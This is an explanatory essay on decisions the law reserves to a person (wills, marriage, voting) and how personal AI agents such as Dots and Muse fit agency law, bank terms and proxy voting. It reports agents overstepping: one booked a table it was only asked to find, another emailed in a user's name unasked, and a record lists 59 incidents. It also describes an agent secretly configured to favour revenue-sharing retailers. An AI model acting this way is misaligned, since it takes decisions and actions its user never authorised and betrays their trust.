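# Non-delegable decisions and personal AI agents

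## What it means to reserve a decision

A reserved decision is one that a person has to make themselves, even when somebody else is ready and able to act for them. Lawyers also call such a decision non-delegable, and making a will is a standard example. They usually have human helpers in mind, such as a relative, a lawyer or a guardian. The same issue arises with personal AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions on behalf of one person. An agent may write that person's email, pay with their card or negotiate their internet bill. The question is which decisions it should leave to the person, even if they would gladly delegate them.

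The probate case *In re Estate of Garrett* (2003) shows what reserving a decision involves and how much help it still allows. The Arkansas Court of Appeals ruled on a will that a dying man had made largely through his brother.

Joe Thomas Garrett had an operation for lung cancer in Little Rock in January 2000, and complications kept him in hospital. On 8 February he had his wife, Carolynne, send for his brother Larry, who lived in Nashville and had been Joe's accountant and financial adviser for years. Larry arrived two days later with a power of attorney, a document in which one person appoints another to act for them in certain matters, and Joe signed it. The brothers discussed what should happen to Joe's property. The next day, on Joe's instructions, Larry went to Springdale, Joe's home town, and relayed the discussion to John Neihouse, an estate lawyer with whom Joe had already discussed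 a will.

Neihouse drafted a will and a trust and faxed the will to the hospital on 12 February. He hurried because the family had told him that Joe might be sedated and on a respirator by the end of the day. A doctor tested Joe's mental state and gave him the maximum score. Larry read the will aloud, and Joe signed it in front of the doctor, a nurse, a social worker and several relatives. Joe died six days later. The will put everything into the trust. After Carolynne's death, the trust was to pay 20 per cent to Larry and 2 per cent to Joe's daughter Joni Hart, who had seen her father three or four times since 1969.

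Hart first alleged in court that Joe had lacked the mental capacity to make a will and that Larry and Carolynne had pressed him into it. The trial judge rejected both claims. On appeal she dropped them and argued instead that the power to make a will is personal and cannot be transferred by a power of attorney, so a will that Larry had arranged under one was invalid. The appeal judges replied that she had raised this argument too late, so their view of it was a remark in passing, though an unqualified one. They wrote that a power of attorney cannot give an agent the power to make a will, because the choice of who gets what at a person's death is "clearly personal and that of the principal alone". They still upheld the will, which they regarded as Joe's own because Larry had been a "conduit or messenger" between him and the lawyer.

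### Four things that can be handed over

The judges could hold both positions because acting for someone involves four jobs: gathering information about the options and what each would cost, recommending one, making the decision, and carrying it out. A person can hand over any of these and keep the rest.

To carry out Joe's decision, Larry briefed the lawyer, found the witnesses and read the document aloud. He had been Joe's financial adviser for years and may have given advice too, although the opinion does not record any. Even with advice, Joe would still have been the one who made the will. Joe gave his instructions before Larry left for Springdale, and he reviewed and signed the finished document, so Larry had little room to add a decision of his own.

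Under Arkansas law, a helper who decides nothing in a will and has little room to influence it can still be suspected of steering the person who signs. Anyone who arranges a will and also gains from it must prove beyond a reasonable doubt that the signer was of sound mind and acting freely. The trial judge did not require Larry and Carolynne to prove this. The appeal court called that a mistake, since Larry had instructed the lawyer and both of them stood to benefit, but it found that the doctor and the other disinterested witnesses had supplied the proof anyway.

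The same division works at much lower stakes. Suppose a woman wants to take three friends to dinner on Friday. She asks her AI agent to help but keeps the choice of restaurant for herself. The agent can search for free tables for four, read the menus and check them against her friends' allergies. It can then recommend the half past seven table at the Italian place. Once she says yes, it can book the table, pay the deposit and write to her friends. Keeping the decision adds one approval step, a pause between the recommendation and the booking while the agent waits for her answer.

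The investor Jason Yeh did not get that pause, according to a *Forbes* story retold in *EqualAI CEO* (Vogel, 2026), an opinion piece by the head of an AI governance organisation. Yeh asked an assistant named Instinct to find open dinner reservations. Instinct booked a table, and Yeh was left with a $200 cancellation fee. He had delegated only the first of the four jobs, but Instinct did all four.

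The jobs are harder to separate than the dinner example suggests. An agent that shows its user three restaurants out of forty has already ruled out thirty-seven, which can largely determine where everybody eats. An agent told to decline an invitation still chooses the words, though hardly anyone would want to reserve the wording of a polite refusal.

### The people involved

The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third)* (2006), an influential summary of American case law, defines agency as a relationship of trust between two people. One, the principal, agrees that the other, the agent, will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent agrees to do so. A post on the Oxford Law Blogs (2025) explains that this matters to outsiders because the agent gains the power to change the principal's legal relations. If an agent with the right authority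 signs a lease for the principal, the principal is bound by it. An AI agent is an agent in the computer science sense, and whether it can also be one in law is a separate question.

Delegation means giving someone else this kind of authority. It usually presupposes that the principal has capacity, the ability to make the decision in question. The legal scholar Alexander Boni-Saenz stresses that capacity is specific to each decision. Someone with early dementia may be able to say where they want to live but unable to manage an investment account. Under the older common law, an agent's authority ended when the principal lost capacity, just when many families needed it. Boni-Saenz's *Personal Delegations* (2013) traces the remedy, the durable power of attorney, to the 1950s. This power stays in force after the principal loses capacity.

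A proxy is someone with authority to do a particular act in another's place, such as casting a vote. A surrogate decides for a person who has lost capacity. Some surrogates hold a durable power of attorney, and others are court-appointed guardians. For medical decisions, state statutes often assign a surrogate automatically from a list of relatives that starts with the spouse. A messenger only passes on or carries out what the principal has already decided. One person can fill more than one of these roles. Larry Garrett held a power of attorney, which made him an agent, and on the trip to Springdale he acted as a messenger. If the doctors had sedated Joe before the fax arrived, Joe would have needed a surrogate for his medical care, but under the court's rule nobody could have made his will for him.

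### What personal agents do in late 2026

Dots are OpenAI's personal agents, a feature of ChatGPT. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that they can browse the web, send email and make purchases on their own initiative, within the accounts the user has connected. OpenAI launched them in September 2026 for people on its $100-a-month plan and opened them to those on its $20 plan on 2 December. *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that Dots will soon have their own email addresses, so a user can copy one in on a message as they would a human assistant.

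In *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, OpenAI advertises one use that involves all four jobs in order. A Dot notices that a television its user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less. It looks up the shop's price-match policy, proposes a refund to the user, and starts the request once the user approves.

Meta released a rival, Muse, in the United States on 8 September. Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* that it reads its user's email, books travel, fills in forms, negotiates and pays by card. Revell (2026) notes in *Meta introduces Muse, a personal AI agent that can send emails* that Meta says it can even sell a car. By late September, people had posted about more modest uses. ABC News' *What to know about Meta's Muse AI agent* (2026) lists forgotten subscriptions, a cheaper internet bill, product returns and unpaid parking tickets.

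Both companies have built in approval steps. A separate system named Sentinel sits between Muse and the internet. It lets low-risk tasks through and asks the user before anything consequential. OpenAI says in *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) that its payment service requires a security check for every purchase. The user sees the items, the total and the card, then confirms with a face or fingerprint scan.

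Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'*, reports that OpenAI expects users to eventually hand purchases over to their agents entirely, subject to limits on spending, category or period. That would be standing authority, meaning permission in advance for a whole class of future acts. A user who grants it for groceries decides once about groceries in general rather than about each basket, which is probably fine.

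But the companies' ambitions go well beyond groceries. *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes an essay in which Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promises everyone an agent that will work around the clock "to improve your relationships, health, career, finances" and more. Relationships and health include marriage and medical treatment, where the law has long been particular about who decides. Few people ever had a human assistant who read all their letters and could pay their bills at any hour, so the limits on such an assistant mattered mainly to the wealthy and the very ill. Now that an agent costs $20 a month, those limits are starting to matter to many more people.

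OpenAI promises in *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) to "keep important decisions in your hands", and it lets users define what their Dots may do alone. Such a setting is weaker than the rule in Garrett's case, because the user who chose it can switch it off. Even if Joe Garrett's power of attorney had authorized Larry to make whatever will Larry thought best, on the court's view the clause would have had no effect. A reservation in this strict sense binds the principal as well as the agent, so it needs a better justification than a preference does.

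### Three separate questions

People debating AI agents easily confuse three questions: which decisions the law now bars people from delegating, which it ought to bar, and which restrictions anyone can enforce in practice. Answering one does not settle the other two, as the Garrett will shows.

On existing law the Arkansas judges were plain: an agent cannot make a will for the principal, with or without a power of attorney.

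Boni-Saenz thinks that this is the wrong rule for some people. *Personal Delegations* considers the same family but supposes that Joe had already lost capacity. Boni-Saenz argues that Larry should then generally have been able to make a will for him, provided that Joe had specifically granted the power beforehand or that a court had appointed Larry guardian. In his view, courts that call the matter too personal to delegate are wrong to think they are protecting Joe's decision, because Joe can no longer make one. Their refusal only leaves in place whatever would happen if nobody decided.

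That argument is strong for people who have lost capacity, but much weaker for someone who is healthy and busy and would rather not be bothered, which is the kind of person advertisements for AI agents are mostly aimed at. If the law stops that person from delegating a decision, they can still make it themselves. The case for letting an AI agent decide for them therefore has to rest on something else, such as the time it saves or how closely its choices match what they would want.

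A rule that reserves a decision can be right and in force and still fail in practice. If Larry had misreported his brother Joe's wishes to the lawyer, Joe could have caught it when he heard the will read out, and again before he signed. An AI agent's user may get no such chance. Vogel cites another investor, Katie Jacobs Stanton, whose assistant sent an email in her name without consulting her. The email was harmless, but she could not have unsent a harmful one.

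Users may also learn of a lapse late. A public record by the security firm Manifold, which Vogel also cites, lists 59 incidents since July 2025. Half of them took 70 days or more to come to light, and a security control detected only 11. The list covers only incidents that somebody noticed and disclosed, so it doesn't measure how often agents overstep, but it suggests that spotting mistakes afterwards may be a weak safeguard.

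Some businesses have shut agents out rather than wait for better controls. Amazon prevents them from buying on its site, and United Airlines said in November that it would block them from booking tickets. These blocks apply whatever the user has told the agent to do, but they stop agents that are only carrying out instructions as well as those that have made a decision for the user.

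## How the law bars proxies, and where an AI agent fits

Adults can do almost anything lawful through somebody else, from selling a house to suing a neighbour or settling the claim. But some acts count only if people do them themselves. In a passage from the Garrett case that Boni-Saenz quotes, the Arkansas judges stated that an agent may act in every matter except those that require personal performance "by their nature, by public policy, or by contract".

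The American Law Institute had used two of those three grounds in section 17 of its *Restatement (Second) of Agency* (1958), under which people may appoint an agent to do an act unless public policy, or an agreement with someone else, requires them to do it personally. The agreement ground applies, for example, when a couple hire a well-known portrait painter. They have bargained for that painter's work, so the painter can't send a student instead. The couple can waive that requirement if they like what the student does, but nobody can waive one that rests on public policy.

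Neither section 17 nor its successor, section 3.04(3) of the *Restatement (Third)*, specifies which acts public policy reserves. Under section 3.04(3), an agent's performance of a non-delegable act does not count as the principal's, but the section gives courts no test for identifying such acts. The Arkansas judges also relied on the nature of the act, which sounds more like a test, but they did little more than call the choice of heirs "clearly personal". Being personal can't be enough by itself to make a decision non-delegable. Few decisions are more personal than consent to surgery, yet Boni-Saenz notes that every American state has a statute on health-care powers of attorney, or an equivalent, that lets people appoint someone to make medical decisions for them.

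### The statutory lists

Some legislatures have listed the decisions that proxies cannot make instead of trying to define them. In England and Wales, the list is in sections 27 to 29 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, which governs decisions for people who have lost capacity. Nobody can use the Act to consent on such a person's behalf to marriage, a civil partnership, sexual relations, a child's adoption or certain uses of embryos and fertility treatment. The Act also does not allow anyone to decide how the person votes in an election or referendum, or to carry out their parental responsibilities, except those relating to a child's property.

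Several English entries have little to do with intimacy. An attorney cannot consent to a detained patient's psychiatric treatment where the Mental Health Act regulates it, because that Act has its own safeguards and Parliament did not want anyone to bypass them. Adoption law likewise has its own procedure for a birth parent who can't consent. Another entry is nearly obsolete because it covers consent to a divorce after two years' separation, a ground that English law abolished in April 2022.

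In the Australian state of Victoria, section 26 of the Powers of Attorney Act 2014 sets similar limits. According to Grano, principal legal officer at the state's Office of the Public Advocate, an attorney cannot make the principal's will, vote for them, consent to their marriage, divorce or sexual relationships, or decide certain matters involving children and surrogacy. The attorney also cannot manage the principal's estate after death or do anything unlawful, though neither of these limits concerns an especially personal decision. Otherwise, the attorney may do anything that a person "can lawfully do by an attorney", a circular definition like the one in the *Restatement*.

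German law requires people to do certain acts in person, and the Civil Code sets this requirement separately for each act rather than in a single list. Under section 1311, a couple must declare their marriage personally and in each other's presence. Under section 2064, people can make a will only in person, and section 2065 prevents them from letting someone else decide who inherits or what they receive. Under section 1750, consent to an adoption cannot be given through a representative.

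French law comes closest to a general category of non-delegable decisions. Under Article 458 of the Civil Code, which covers adults under legal protection, no one may assist or represent the adult in acts whose nature implies "strictly personal" consent, unless a specific law provides otherwise. Its examples all concern family ties: declaring a child's birth, recognising a child, exercising parental authority over a child's person, choosing or changing a child's name, and consenting to one's own adoption or one's child's. Other articles require French citizens to be present at their own weddings and forbid a guardian to make a will for the person in their care.

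| Act | England and Wales | Victoria | Germany | France |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marrying | Reserved | Reserved | Reserved | Reserved |
| Making a will | – | Reserved | Reserved | Reserved |
| Consenting to adoption | Reserved | Some matters involving children | Reserved | Reserved |
| Voting | Reserved | Reserved | – | – |
| Consenting to sexual relations | Reserved | Reserved | – | – |
| Consenting to divorce | One kind only | Reserved | – | – |

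A dash means only that the provisions described above do not list that decision. German electoral law, for example, deals with voting separately, and wills are missing from the English column because a court can make one for a person who has lost capacity.

Marriage is the only act that clearly appears in all four columns. The lists are also short, and none covers selling the family home, resigning from a job or borrowing a large sum, any of which can change a person's life more than voting does.

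The lists also differ in whom they protect. The English sections apply only to people who lack capacity, and their wording ("Nothing in this Act permits...") withholds permission rather than creating a prohibition. If a healthy adult wanted someone else to choose their spouse, marriage law would apply, not the Mental Capacity Act. Article 458 also covers only protected adults, whereas the German rules on weddings and wills bind everybody. Most people who pay for a personal AI agent are healthy adults, so the longest lists do not apply to them.

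### Powers that need specific words

American law has a middle tier between acts that no agent may do and acts that any broad authority covers. NCCUSL, a national conference of state-appointed lawyers, drafted the *Uniform Power of Attorney Act* (2006) as a model statute, mainly about money and property, for state legislatures to adopt. Under section 201, even an agent with authority to do everything the principal could do may not do certain acts unless the document grants that power in specific words.

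The powers that require an express grant include making gifts, creating or revoking a trust during the principal's lifetime, and changing who will receive an asset such as a life insurance payout. An agent also needs an express grant to delegate their authority, to waive the principal's rights to a survivor's pension, or to change who takes over jointly owned property when one owner dies.

NCCUSL's reason for requiring express words for such acts is that they put the principal's property and estate plan at risk. It does not claim that they are too personal to delegate, and it accepts that an agent may need to perform some of them to carry out the principal's plans. In a survey before the drafting, more than 70 per cent of respondents favoured requiring express words for gifts. Most of the 371 responses came from lawyers who specialise in estates and the affairs of older people.

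Even with an express grant, an agent who is not the principal's spouse, ancestor or descendant may not use the power to enrich themselves or anyone they have a legal duty to support, unless the document provides otherwise. As Joe's brother, Larry Garrett would have needed an additional provision allowing him to give himself any of Joe's property.

The specific words also compensate for reduced outside scrutiny under the model statute. Banks had often refused to honour powers of attorney, so the statute penalises unjustified refusals and, in return, does not require banks to investigate the agent. Because fewer outsiders would ask questions, NCCUSL wanted the principal to think harder at the start. It adds in its official comment that people would ideally take advice before granting these powers.

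Whether a decision falls in the forbidden tier depends more on its legal form than on its consequences. An agent cannot change the principal's will but can, with the right clause, decide who gets the principal's life insurance and pension savings after death. For many families, those are worth more than anything in the will.

### When an agent does a reserved act anyway

If an agent exceeds their authority in an ordinary matter, the principal can approve the deal afterwards. Even if the principal doesn't approve it, they may have to honour it, because the law protects outsiders who reasonably relied on the agent's apparent authority.

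Neither route should work for a reserved act, since under both *Restatements* the agent's performance does not count as the principal's. If Larry had composed a will on his own judgment and signed it, Joe could not have made it valid by telling the family that he approved. He would have had to make a will himself. Missing words in the middle tier are easier to fix, because a principal who still has capacity can grant the power and let the agent try again.

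An act that breaks one of these rules can still be valid. In Germany, a marriage that breaks the personal-presence rule is generally valid until a court annuls it, and a court usually cannot annul it once the couple have lived together as spouses for five years. By then, annulment would presumably hurt the people the rule protects.

### Whether an AI agent is an agent in law

Under all these rules, the agent is a person or an organization. Section 10 of the Mental Capacity Act allows people to give a lasting power of attorney only to an adult or, for property matters alone, to a trust corporation, which is a company legally permitted to act as a trustee. Under NCCUSL's model, an agent must be a person, a term that includes individuals and entities such as companies. An AI system is neither an individual nor a legal entity, so nobody can appoint Muse or a Dot as their attorney under either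 statute. The American wording seems to allow a company to accept the power itself and exercise it through software, in which case the company would be the agent and have an agent's duties.

Deborah DeMott, a law professor who was the sole Reporter (lead drafter) of the *Restatement (Third)*, takes the same view of agency law as a whole in *When Agentic AI Met the Common Law of Agency* (2026). Mik's review of the article, *A Warning on Agentic AI* (2026), quotes its central claim that agentic AI is "an instrumentality created by its developer and deployed by its user", or in plainer terms, a tool. Software cannot consent to an agency relationship or owe anyone loyalty, even if it can work unsupervised. Mik adds that an agent must have assets of its own to pay for losses. That point is weaker, since a penniless human can be an agent, but the argument does not depend on it.

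DeMott also warns that people who want AI systems to be agents may not like all the legal consequences. Agency law often treats a principal as knowing the important facts that the agent knows. If an AI agent were legally an agent and read an emailed notice from a landlord that its user never opened, the user might count as having received the notice. DeMott sees some appeal in this because it would make it harder for companies to hide behind opaque systems. Mik is more cautious because the doctrine was made for human knowledge, and it is unclear what a neural network "knows" or how anyone would extract it.

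The two also disagree about apparent authority. DeMott thinks the doctrine could help to hold a business liable when it presents an AI tool to the public as though the tool could speak for it. Mik replies that customers may not notice that there is a second party. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), for example, a Canadian tribunal treated the airline's chatbot as part of its website. Mik also argues that if the software is merely a tool, its user is liable anyway, so the doctrine adds nothing. The first objection fits a shop's own bot better than a personal agent, because someone who gets an email from a Dot's own address may well think they are dealing with someone's assistant.

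Other scholars make more use of agency law. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) uses it and the economic theory of principal-agent problems to identify what can go wrong when people hand tasks to AI systems. In *AI Agents and the Law*, Riedl and Desai (2025) find that the legal and technical ideas of an agent partly match. Lawyers and computer scientists both know that instructions are always incomplete, and both have methods for keeping an agent to what its principal wants. Desai and Riedl (2026) argue that ordinary software design may address some of agency law's concerns more firmly than the law does for human agents. A server can block a forbidden request, whereas a court can usually act only after a human agent has broken the rules.

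Much of this is compatible with DeMott's view. One can use agency law to understand how delegation to software can fail without claiming that software is an agent. DeMott objects to borrowing the law's vocabulary selectively, so that "agent" and "authority" lose their legal meaning.

A more serious problem for the tool view is that people use the same software in very different ways. *Acting with AI* (2026), a paper on liability for accidents and other harm, distinguishes between pure tool use, collaborative planning (in which the user and the system work out a course of action together) and "autonomous drift". It leaves pure tool use to the ordinary law on defective products and warnings. For collaborative planning, it uses a test that courts apply to independent contractors, based on how much control the hiring party had. On this approach, an AI agent that books the flight its user picked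 and one that helps plan the whole trip could fall under different rules, even if they run on the same model.

The tool view also fits poorly when an AI agent may serve interests other than the user's. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a shopping agent whose developer has configured it, through instructions the user never sees, to favour retailers that share their revenue. An ordinary tool such as a hammer has no such bias. A human agent who took secret commissions would breach a duty of loyalty, but a tool owes no such duty, so the user's protection would have to come from elsewhere, for instance from consumer law.

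*Agentic AI Part II*, by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, notes that American courts have not settled who is responsible for what an AI agent does, though the firm expects that such agents will not count as legal persons. On the narrow question of status, DeMott's argument is more convincing, because the statutes define agents as persons, and legislators rather than engineers decide who is a person.

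### Whose act it is

If an AI agent is a tool, its acts must be attributed to someone, and contract law already attributes them to the user. Nearly every American state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999. Under section 14, two "electronic agents" (programs that act without human review) can form a contract even if no individual knew what they did or read the terms. Under the official comment, such a program is a tool of the person who employs it, and that person is generally responsible for the results.

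UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for trade law, reached a similar position in its 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting, a template for national legislation. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, it attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose. But the other party cannot rely on an action the user could not reasonably have expected if that party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. For example, a shop might have trouble enforcing an automated sale of 4,000 light bulbs to one household.

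American banks have recently written a much harsher version into their own terms. They first tried to keep AI agents out. Albu (2026), in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*, reports that by mid-October Citi did not let outside agents log in to accounts or make transactions, and JPMorgan Chase planned to block them. Bank of America was limiting their access while it worked out who would be liable for payments authorised by an AI, and it wanted a human to approve money leaving an account. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* reports that banks have nonetheless found agents operating inside accounts, in many cases because customers had given them a username and password.

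In November the banks addressed liability for AI agents' actions. Citi (2026) added a Section H to its online user agreement that cautions customers against using outside AI agents and makes customers responsible for what those agents do. A Korean news report by 송 (2026), *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다*, gives the details. Once customers have given an agent their login, Citi treats everything the agent does as authorised, even if it misreads an instruction or exceeds what the customer allowed. Customers are also responsible for what a thief does with a leaked login. Citi accepts no duty to check that an agent's actions match the customer's instructions. These terms apply unless the law requires otherwise, and the added liability does not cover Citi's own AI agents.

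Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) similarly announced that, from 24 November, the bank may treat requests that arrive through an outside AI tool as if they came directly from the customer.

Wells Fargo was already strict about human helpers. Under the May version of its *Online Access Agreement* (2026), customers authorise every transaction that their delegates make, "including those you did not want or intend". But human delegates have their own usernames and passwords, so the bank can tell them from the customer. It also offers customers tools to control what each delegate can do, in some cases limiting them to viewing accounts. An AI agent that logs in with the customer's own password bypasses both the separate login and these controls.

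It is uncertain whether the new terms will hold up. Federal rules called Regulation E limit what consumers lose to unauthorised transfers. A bank that defines every transfer by an agent as authorised takes those transfers outside that limit before any dispute begins. 송 also reports an argument for the banks. Under the consumer finance regulator's official interpretation, customers who give someone access are fully liable if that person exceeds the permission given, until they tell the bank to stop that person. But the interpretation's examples are people such as relatives and colleagues, and apparently no court or regulator has applied it to software. The claim about thieves looks the weakest because it treats the use of a stolen password as the customer's instruction. The statute behind Regulation E also bars consumers from signing away the rights it gives them.

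In the meantime, if a customer tells their agent never to move money without asking and it moves money anyway, the terms give that instruction no force between the customer and the bank.

### The gap between the two sets of rules

Rules against proxies apply when another person acts for the principal. An AI agent is not another person, and its actions count, at least in contract, as the user's own. A rule against deciding for someone else may therefore not cover an AI agent. DeMott's view sensibly denies AI systems an agent's legal powers, but it may also exempt them from an agent's legal limits.

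The effect is clearest in the middle tier. Suppose a widower gives an AI agent the password to his retirement account and asks it to keep his finances in order. The agent finds that the account still names his late wife as beneficiary and replaces her with his eldest son. The man dies a month later without having checked the account. A niece with a general power of attorney could not have made that change, because a power of attorney must expressly authorize it, and the pension company could have asked to see that authorization. The AI agent holds no power of attorney, so section 201 does not apply to it, and the company saw only an instruction from its customer's login.

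His other children would say that he never decided anything, and they seem to have the better argument. Attribution rules exist mainly to protect people who deal with an automated system and need to know who is bound by the deal. The eldest son made no deal and gave nothing in return. It is reasonable to hold the father responsible for what his software does to other people, but that does not mean he chose his heir. A court could accept that AI agents are tools and still hold that this decision was not his. It could also treat the login as the father's own act, especially if he had left the agent with wide permissions for years.

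Sub-delegation raises the same problem. Under the model statute, a daughter who manages her father's money under a power of attorney can pass her authority on to someone else only if the document specifically allows it. If an AI agent is only a tool, she can give it the job without that permission, because she hasn't passed on any authority. That answer is easier to accept when the software adds up his bills than when it chooses his investments.

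Existing formal requirements already keep software from completing many of the acts in the forbidden tier. Marrying in Germany requires appearing in person at a register office, which software can't do. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act does not cover wills, and the federal statute on electronic signatures excludes wills, adoption and divorce. These exclusions stop software from completing the act with a click, though they were not aimed at AI agents. The protection is weaker wherever a legislature moves a personal act online.

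The wording of a reservation also matters. Section 17 of the older *Restatement* is about an act done "by another", and section 2065 of the German code is about leaving a choice to another person, so a lawyer could argue that neither applies to a machine. Section 2064 leaves less room for that argument, because it requires the testator to act in person, whoever or whatever the substitute might be. German law also requires a will made without a notary to be entirely in the testator's own handwriting, so it cannot be printed, but the testator could still copy out a will that an AI agent had composed.

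## Voting

Under English law, nobody may decide how to vote on behalf of a person who has lost mental capacity. But a British voter who will be away on polling day can appoint a friend to vote in their place. France also lets absent voters appoint another voter, and they don't have to prove that they will be away, according to *Proxy voting*, an official guide from Service-Public.

The two rules are compatible because the law treats a proxy as a messenger. The voter chooses the candidate, and the proxy only casts the ballot. Even so, a ministerial reply published by the Assemblée nationale, France's lower house of parliament, describes proxy voting as a departure from the constitutional principles of a secret and personal vote. Proxy voting therefore needs rules to prevent manipulation and fraud, according to the reply.

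### How a proxy vote works in Britain

Under the UK government's guidance, *Voting by proxy*, a voter can appoint a proxy for a general election if they will be abroad for work on election day, or because of illness or disability. The voter chooses someone they trust, who must be on the electoral register, entitled to vote in that type of election and able to vote at the voter's polling station. The deadline to apply is 5 pm, six working days before the election. If an emergency arises after that, the voter can apply until 5 pm on election day, but a medical or work emergency requires a signature from someone such as a doctor or an employer.

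She then tells her friend which candidate she wants. On polling day, he takes his own photo ID to her polling station and votes on her behalf. If her trip is cancelled, she can still vote in person as long as he hasn't already voted for her.

A proxy appointment can last for one election or indefinitely. Even an indefinite appointment only authorises the proxy to cast the person's vote, not to choose how to vote. The companion guidance, *Voting as a proxy for someone else*, tells proxies to find out which candidate or referendum outcome the person wants before they vote.

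Under the *Elections Act 2022*, one person can be a proxy for two voters, or for up to four if at least two of them are registered from abroad. This limit applies to parliamentary elections and to local elections in England. Torridge District Council warns that a proxy who votes on behalf of too many people commits an offence, and so does a voter who knowingly appoints someone already at the limit.

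The nurse has no reliable way to check that her friend followed her instructions. Under section 66 of the Representation of the People Act 1983, reproduced in Mid Sussex District Council's *Notification of secrecy requirements*, a proxy may tell the voter how he voted on her behalf, but nobody else. She can ask him, but she can't demand to see the marked ballot paper, because it is an offence to induce anyone to display one. If he voted for somebody else and lies about it, she will probably never find out. He is supposed to act only as her messenger, but the secret ballot means that nobody can supervise him. Her main protections are her judgement of his character and the limit on how many people a proxy can vote for, which means that a dishonest proxy can misuse four votes at most.

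An AI agent can't be a proxy, because it can't be on the electoral register, but it could still affect a proxy vote. If the nurse's agent can send email in her name, it could tell the friend who is her proxy to vote for a candidate she never chose. He would do so in good faith, and everyone involved would seem to have followed the rules.

### Why shareholders can delegate

Company law allows far more delegation. Shareholders can appoint proxies and let them decide how to vote, and people who invest through a fund usually don't vote at all, because the fund's manager votes for them. Many managers rely on proxy advisers, such as ISS and Glass Lewis, which study shareholder proposals and recommend how to vote.

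In January 2026 the asset-management arm of JPMorgan Chase decided to stop using proxy advisers in the United States, which the bank called an industry first in a memo seen by Reuters. It is replacing them with an internal AI system named Proxy IQ. Torrenzano (2026), in *Jamie Dimon's bombshell on proxy advisory delivers a body blow*, writes that the unit manages more than $7 trillion and will rely solely on this "AI-driven voting platform". But Braswell, Emmerich and colleagues (2026), in *New Year, New Proxy Voting Landscape*, write that Proxy IQ will analyse data from more than 3,000 annual meetings and make recommendations to portfolio managers. On that account people still make the decisions, though a manager who accepted every recommendation would decide very little.

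Some large fund managers already let investors choose from a menu of voting policies, but only 2 per cent of those eligible joined Vanguard's pilot. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (Fulay, Demir and colleagues, 2025) proposes going further by giving each investor in a fund an AI representative. A language model would learn an investor's views from questions and perhaps a long interview, then estimate how likely that investor is to support each resolution. The fund would combine the estimates, weighted by how much each person had invested.

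The method of combining investors' predicted votes can change the result. If a hundred investors with equal stakes are each 60 per cent likely to support a resolution, averaging the probabilities gives 60 per cent support. Converting each probability into a vote for the more likely choice first gives 100 per cent. Fulay and colleagues leave both options open. They also hope that the representatives will eventually vote as investors would if they had time to study every proposal. That would be hard to test, since few investors study the proposals.

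Fulay and colleagues see shareholder voting as a good place to try out AI representation in general. A trial there can show how accurate the software is, but it can't settle whether citizens should use it, because shareholder votes are attached to property. Someone with a thousand shares usually has ten times the votes of someone with a hundred, and can sell the votes along with the shares. Public elections are meant to exclude both extra votes for wealth and the sale of votes.

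### Augmented democracy

In 2018, the physicist César Hidalgo proposed augmented democracy, in which each citizen would have a digital twin, software that models their views and predicts how they would vote on each bill before parliament. Hidalgo explains in *Augmented Democracy*, a set of questions and answers, that the twin would learn from surveys, from its user's corrections and, if the user agreed, from habits such as which newspapers they read. Users would keep their data in a personal data store and choose the prediction algorithm from an open marketplace.

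Hidalgo's argument for the twin is that people lack time rather than technology. Madrid let its residents vote on how to spend €30 million of public money, but only a few proposals got more than a few dozen votes. A Chilean website that asks citizens about bills in the senate had run for over a decade and still drew only a few thousand votes per bill. If people ignore a few such questions, asking more won't help unless answering takes less effort.

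Hidalgo proposes unofficial, non-binding experiments in which digital twins would vote on bills, not choose politicians. When the organisers of the TED conference polled their Twitter followers about the idea, 47 per cent were in favour, but Hidalgo says many had misread it as software that would elect politicians for them. A twin that only predicts a person's vote leaves the decision to that person, and the legal and moral difficulty begins when somebody counts the prediction as a vote.

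### How well models predict votes

Hidalgo thought at the time that the technology was not ready. *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo, 2024) was an early test with language models, using data from Brazil's 2022 presidential election. Volunteers on a website saw pairs of policy proposals from the programmes of the two main candidates, Lula and Bolsonaro, and picked the one they preferred. The 267 participants made 8,719 choices among 67 proposals. The researchers trained six models on half of the participants and had them predict the choices of the other half.

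The best model was right about 77 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The models also usually beat a crude rule that left-wingers always prefer Lula's proposals and conservatives always prefer Bolsonaro's. But *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026), a doctoral thesis that includes the experiment, reports that all six models were more accurate for liberals than for conservatives and centrists, and for people with a college education than for those without.

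These models had seen none of the choices of the people in the test half and worked from profiles giving details such as age, sex, education and political leaning. They were estimating what people of a certain type prefer, more as a pollster would than a trusted friend, so they were not really digital twins.

Newer models do better on an easier task. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026) used a long-running American survey to test Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. They gave each model a voter's race, gender, age, education, ideology and interest in politics and asked which presidential candidate that person had chosen. For 5,141 people who voted for Biden or Trump in 2020, both models were right about 85 per cent of the time. An agent that had read years of its user's email would have much more information, so it could probably predict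 that user's vote more accurately.

Atkinson and Saproza (2026), in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, tested which party Gemini 3 Flash advises people to vote for, given their views. For each of 6,022 Germans who had voted in the 2025 federal election, they gave the model the person's positions on taxes and spending, immigration and climate change, and how much each issue mattered to them. They compared its advice with the person's actual vote and with the party that a simple formula placed closest to them, based on experts' ratings of where the parties stand.

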